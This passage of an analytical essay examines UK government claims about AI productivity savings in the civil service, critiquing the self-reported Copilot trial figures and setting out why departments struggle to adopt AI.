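Labour ministers have been much more specific than Colvile about what they want from AI. In January 2025 they promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation, as Bowie (2026) recalled in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, and to save tens of billions of pounds by changing how government works. One of the clearest examples so far is Justice Transcribe, which writes up probation officers' meetings with the offenders they supervise in the community, a job the officers would otherwise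 do themselves. Bowie reports that it has summarised more than 150,000 meetings and saved over 25,000 hours of staff time.

That comes to ten minutes a meeting, which is believable for a task that is mostly typing. The total is about a year's work for 15 full-time staff. This is useful for an overstretched service, but ministers would need a great many such tools to save billions.

### What 26 minutes a day is worth

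The best-known evidence for larger savings comes from a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Copilot is built into office software and uses a large language model to draft emails, summarise documents and take meeting notes. About 20,000 civil servants took part and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Policy officials used Copilot to make sense of jargon and work through consultations, and work coaches used it to support job seekers more quickly.

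Microsoft, which sells Copilot, describes the result as nearly two weeks saved per person each year, or the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back. Both are mostly conversions of the 26-minute figure, so if that figure is wrong, they are wrong too. Twenty-six minutes is a little under 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and 6% of 20,000 people is about 1,200.

A parliamentary letter of March 2026 questioned the figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The participants estimated their own time savings. Someone who asks Copilot to summarise a long report has to guess how long it would have taken to read, and may forget the time spent checking the summary or fixing a clumsy draft. A stronger test would give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a group, then compare how much work each half finished and how good it was.

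A saving of 26 minutes a day adds up to 130 minutes over a five-day week. But in the much larger 2025 People Survey, the annual survey of civil service staff, only 27% of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week.

Both results can be accurate because they describe different groups. Everyone in the trial had Copilot, and departments had reason to give it to staff who handle a lot of documents and email. The People Survey also covers staff such as prison officers and driving examiners, who spend much less of the day writing, and staff who have no AI tool at work or have never opened theirs. The trial figure is also an average, which a few enthusiasts can raise, while the survey figure is a share of people.

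Multiplying 26 minutes a day by the whole civil service very likely exaggerates the benefit. If the 27% saved as much as the people in the trial, 130 minutes a week, and everyone else saved nothing, the average across all respondents would be about 35 minutes a week, or seven minutes a day. If everyone else instead saved just under an hour a week, the average would be about 16 minutes a day. The true figure could be higher if the 27% saved far more than the people in the trial.

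If all 520,000 civil servants saved 26 minutes a day, they would free up the time of about 30,000 full-time staff. At a generous £70,000 each for pay, pensions and overheads, even that exaggerated total is worth £2.1 billion a year. The government estimates that technology could save up to £45 billion a year, more than 20 times as much. Most of that would have to come from the rest of the public sector, especially the NHS, and from older kinds of technology, such as online services that replace paper forms and phone calls.

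The government has firm plans for almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, including £9 billion from the NHS, according to the IFS, a research institute that studies the public finances. That is less than a third of £45 billion, and AI is only one way of achieving it. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* noted that there was no agreed view on whether AI gains of this kind were feasible or what they would cost.

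Saving staff time also doesn't save money by itself. If seventeen people each save 26 minutes a day, they free up roughly one full-time post between them, but the time is spread across seventeen jobs, so there is no single post to cut. The department spends less only if it leaves a vacancy unfilled, cuts overtime or stops hiring agency staff, and it has to pay for the AI tools in the meantime. Otherwise the benefit depends on how staff use the extra time, which may go into answering more letters or into writing longer ones.

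Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* describes research on AI transcription in which social workers hoped that less paperwork would give them more time with the people they help. Some managers suggested that they might instead use the time to give each social worker more cases. A productivity measure that counted only cases would show this as an improvement, at least until overworked staff began to leave or make mistakes.

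The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, made a broader criticism in a May 2026 briefing. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the institute found most studies look narrowly at time or cost, and warned that one productivity estimate can steer decisions worth billions of pounds and commit government to a technology for years. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* adds that AI companies can shape the evidence by funding studies, providing the tools or publishing their own reports. The institute wants ranges instead of single figures, and longer, independent studies that also measure errors, service quality and staff well-being.

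The Copilot figure fails most of these tests. It is a single average of users' own estimates, and it leaves out the quality of their work. But this is a weakness in the evidence about one product. AI might save far more by handling a whole process, such as a routine benefit claim, than by helping an official write emails, and a trial of an office assistant can't show how large those savings would be.

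### Why departments find AI hard to adopt

*The Scaling State*, published in October 2026 by Re:State, the think tank formerly called Reform, argues that government has published digital strategies "like clockwork" but struggled to turn them into results. It attributes this to how government handles funding, procurement, accountability and ownership.

Old IT systems are the most basic obstacle. An AI tool can draft a reply to a pensioner in seconds, but it needs the pensioner's record to get the reply right. If the record is in a decades-old database that newer software can't access, an official has to look it up and copy it across, which takes up much of the time saved.

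Funding rules can make such systems hard to replace. Departments usually win money for a project with a fixed budget and an end date, but software needs people to keep improving it for as long as anyone uses it. The savings may also go to a different budget from the one that paid, and costs can shift too. If a hospital buys a tool that gets patients home sooner, the local council may have to start paying for their care earlier. Procurement is also slow, so an AI product that takes officials a year to specify and buy may be out of date when it arrives. Colvile's earlier case for agile in-house teams applies well here, because they can switch to a better model without renegotiating a contract.

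The Productivity Institute's *An Old Challenge in the New Era* concludes that the main barrier is a persistent lack of basic capabilities in public organisations, which it considers a bigger problem than the technology itself. Its examples of past failures include Horizon, the accounting system whose faults led the Post Office to prosecute innocent branch managers. Horizon is particularly relevant to AI because the Post Office trusted a computer's output over the people who said it was wrong. A department using AI needs staff who know the subject well enough to spot a bad answer and have the authority to overrule it.

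Staff do not seem to be the main source of resistance. The FDA (2026), a union for senior civil servants and managers, surveyed 2,000 civil service managers for a report with the Fabian Society and said that many workers were eager to use AI. It called cutting headcount first a "false economy", because the people who know how the work is done are the ones who can redesign it. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but the argument is sound for any service whose employees know rules that are mostly unwritten.

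French officials have found something similar. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) describes "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff adopt on their own initiative and outside any rules. If staff adopt a tool before their employer has decided how to provide it safely, staff reluctance can't be what is holding it back. The French case also suggests that some of these difficulties are common to large governments and not specific to Whitehall.

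The obstacles support about half of Colvile's diagnosis. Rigid project budgets and slow procurement are habits of the state, and officials keep to them for much the same reasons that regulators are cautious. Old systems and missing skills fit the rival explanations better, since they also come from years of putting off investment and relying on contractors for expertise. Changing officials' incentives won't connect a 30-year-old database to other systems, and a department that has lost its engineers will have to pay for new ones before it saves any money.
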